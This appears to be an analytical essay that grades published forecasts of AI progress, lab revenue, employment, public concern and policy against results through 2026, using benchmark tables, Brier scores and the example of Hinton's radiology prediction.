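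The scenario has stayed fixed while its writers have revised their forecasts. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A fair comparison with other forecasters has to use the forecasts everyone had on record on the same date.

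### Who was closer on AI progress and revenue

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked readers to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
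|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
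| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, with two nearly exact and only one too high. The forecasts about the world outside AI laboratories were much worse. Revenue was almost double the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, which explains part of the error. But even a forecaster who started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

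Many participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it. For revenue, only 58% did, so these forecasters were overconfident as well as wrong.

Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast AI test scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect the same test scores as everyone else and still think human-level AI is decades away if they think the tests measure the wrong things. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about this.

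AI progress was then faster than most forecasts for 2026 had predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd would have advised expecting what company leaders predicted in six months to happen in six to eighteen.

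Some of the misses were very large. In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted less, but the score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Todd's revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

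Few forecasters foresaw how fast AI would advance in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these seven famous problems carried a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which results in a Brier score of 0.86.

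Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI progress. You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* describes a follow-up to a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four tests, and domain experts had given 24.6%. On a single yes-or-no question that resolved yes, those answers would have Brier scores of 0.82 and 0.57, both worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

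This is strong evidence that superforecasters' skill at geopolitics did not carry over to AI progress, but weaker evidence about who will be right next. FrontierMath, coding tests and time horizons all rise when a better model comes out, so five misses in the same direction are little more evidence than one would be. When progress speeds up, whoever gave the highest numbers looks best, whether or not they had good reasons. Todd also says the forecasts were rushed, but scores them alongside everyone else's.

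The scores of company leaders' forecasts also depend on the grader's rules. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the best-known public predictions. Of the five that had come due by September 2026, it counts only one as a hit, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site counts a late prediction as wrong, whereas Todd counts one that comes true a year late as fairly good. Todd's rule would be more useful to a company planning to hire, and the site's to an investor with a loan due in December.

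### Growth, jobs and politics so far

People who expected fast AI progress were mostly right, but big effects on the economy have not followed so far. Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that AI got much better very fast and finds it puzzling that growth and job losses have not appeared.

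Being right about AI's capabilities doesn't show that a forecaster is right about its effects. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any radiologist and the profession would disappear. US regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but the number of radiologists is expected to keep growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's account of the mistake.

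Hinton gives two reasons: cheaper, faster reading led hospitals to do more scans, and his idea of the job came from a former student who only read scans, while most radiologists do much more.

Lower prices alone are unlikely to explain why demand for radiologists has held up. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan costs $200, of which $80 pays for the radiologist's time, and AI cuts that time by a fifth. The scan now costs $184, or 8% less. To keep radiologists as busy as before, hospitals would have to do 25% more scans, which is a very strong response to an 8% price cut. An increase that large is more plausible if a shortage of radiologists, not high prices, had been limiting the number of scans. A health economist could have raised both points in 2016 without knowing anything about neural networks.

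The lack of a visible effect in 2026 doesn't show that the economists were right either, because almost every forecaster expected little to happen by now. Even *AI 2027* has unemployment rising by only one percentage point in the year to October 2027. The survey's economists expected growth to average between 2.0% and 3.3% in the late 2020s, depending on how fast AI advanced. US growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next, so one year of data isn't enough to tell which of those paths the country is on. Unemployment was 4.28% in February 2026, according to figures Citadel Securities quoted, which is consistent with all of them.

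Labor force participation may give an earlier signal. Karger and colleagues report that the median economist expects it to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. That is a drop of 0.7 percentage points a year, much faster than an aging population would normally cause.

The use of AI at work has grown faster than expected. Most of the forecasts that Todd scored put the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 4% by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. The survey's economists, starting from about 3% in late 2024, expected 10% at the beginning of 2030. If the two measures are the same and the share keeps rising by 2.7 points a year, it will reach 10% in mid-2027. Together with the revenue figures, this suggests that forecasters have underestimated the early spread of AI as well as its abilities.

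Hours of AI use don't measure job losses, and revenue measures only what customers pay. Business Standard cites a global PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI every day and 6% used AI agents. People who expected fast AI progress and slow economic effects have been closest so far, though too little time has passed to test whether the economic effects will be slow.

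Forecasters who follow AI closely have been least accurate about public opinion. The AI Digest's participants and the *AI 2027* team both expected far more public concern about AI than surveys found. Epoch AI's review compares this to economists' complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their technology. Political scientists might have avoided the error, because they know voters asked to name the country's biggest problem usually say the economy, immigration or the government.

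The scenario's record on governments is mixed. It correctly predicted no serious US regulation by late 2026. Zvi notes that there is a new national policy on screening orders for genetic material, but that senators were still calling for action on AI in November. The scenario was wrong about the date of China's national effort, and about security. It predicted that the leading company would be protected against well-resourced terrorists and criminal hackers, a standard that Lifland and colleagues don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has met. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also starts from AI progress, predicted a formal government project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* finds growing involvement by national security agencies but no such project, and leaves the prediction open.

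Forecasts that differ more sharply will come due over the next few years.

| Date | What the forecast expects | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Chances of between under 1% and 15% that the US has adopted each of six policies | Survey economists |
| Spring 2027 | A recession begins | Citrini memo |
| October 2027 | Unemployment has risen by a point in a year; 20% of Americans call AI the top problem | *AI 2027* |
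| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2% | Citrini memo |
| Start of 2030 | Participation is 59.1% and unemployment 6%, if AI progress is rapid | Survey economists |

If no recession begins in spring 2027, Citrini's analysts can reply that they described a scenario and that firms adopted AI more slowly than it assumed. The economists can't make that reply about the six policies, because those forecasts don't depend on a premise. But the policy forecasts won't separate good forecasters from bad ones. If Congress hasn't passed the "Manhattan Project" for AI, the most likely of the six, by the end of December, an economist who gave it 15% will score 0.0225 and one who gave it 1% will score 0.0001. Both scores are close to the perfect score of zero, and neither shows any skill at predicting what Congress would do if AI could replace every clerk.
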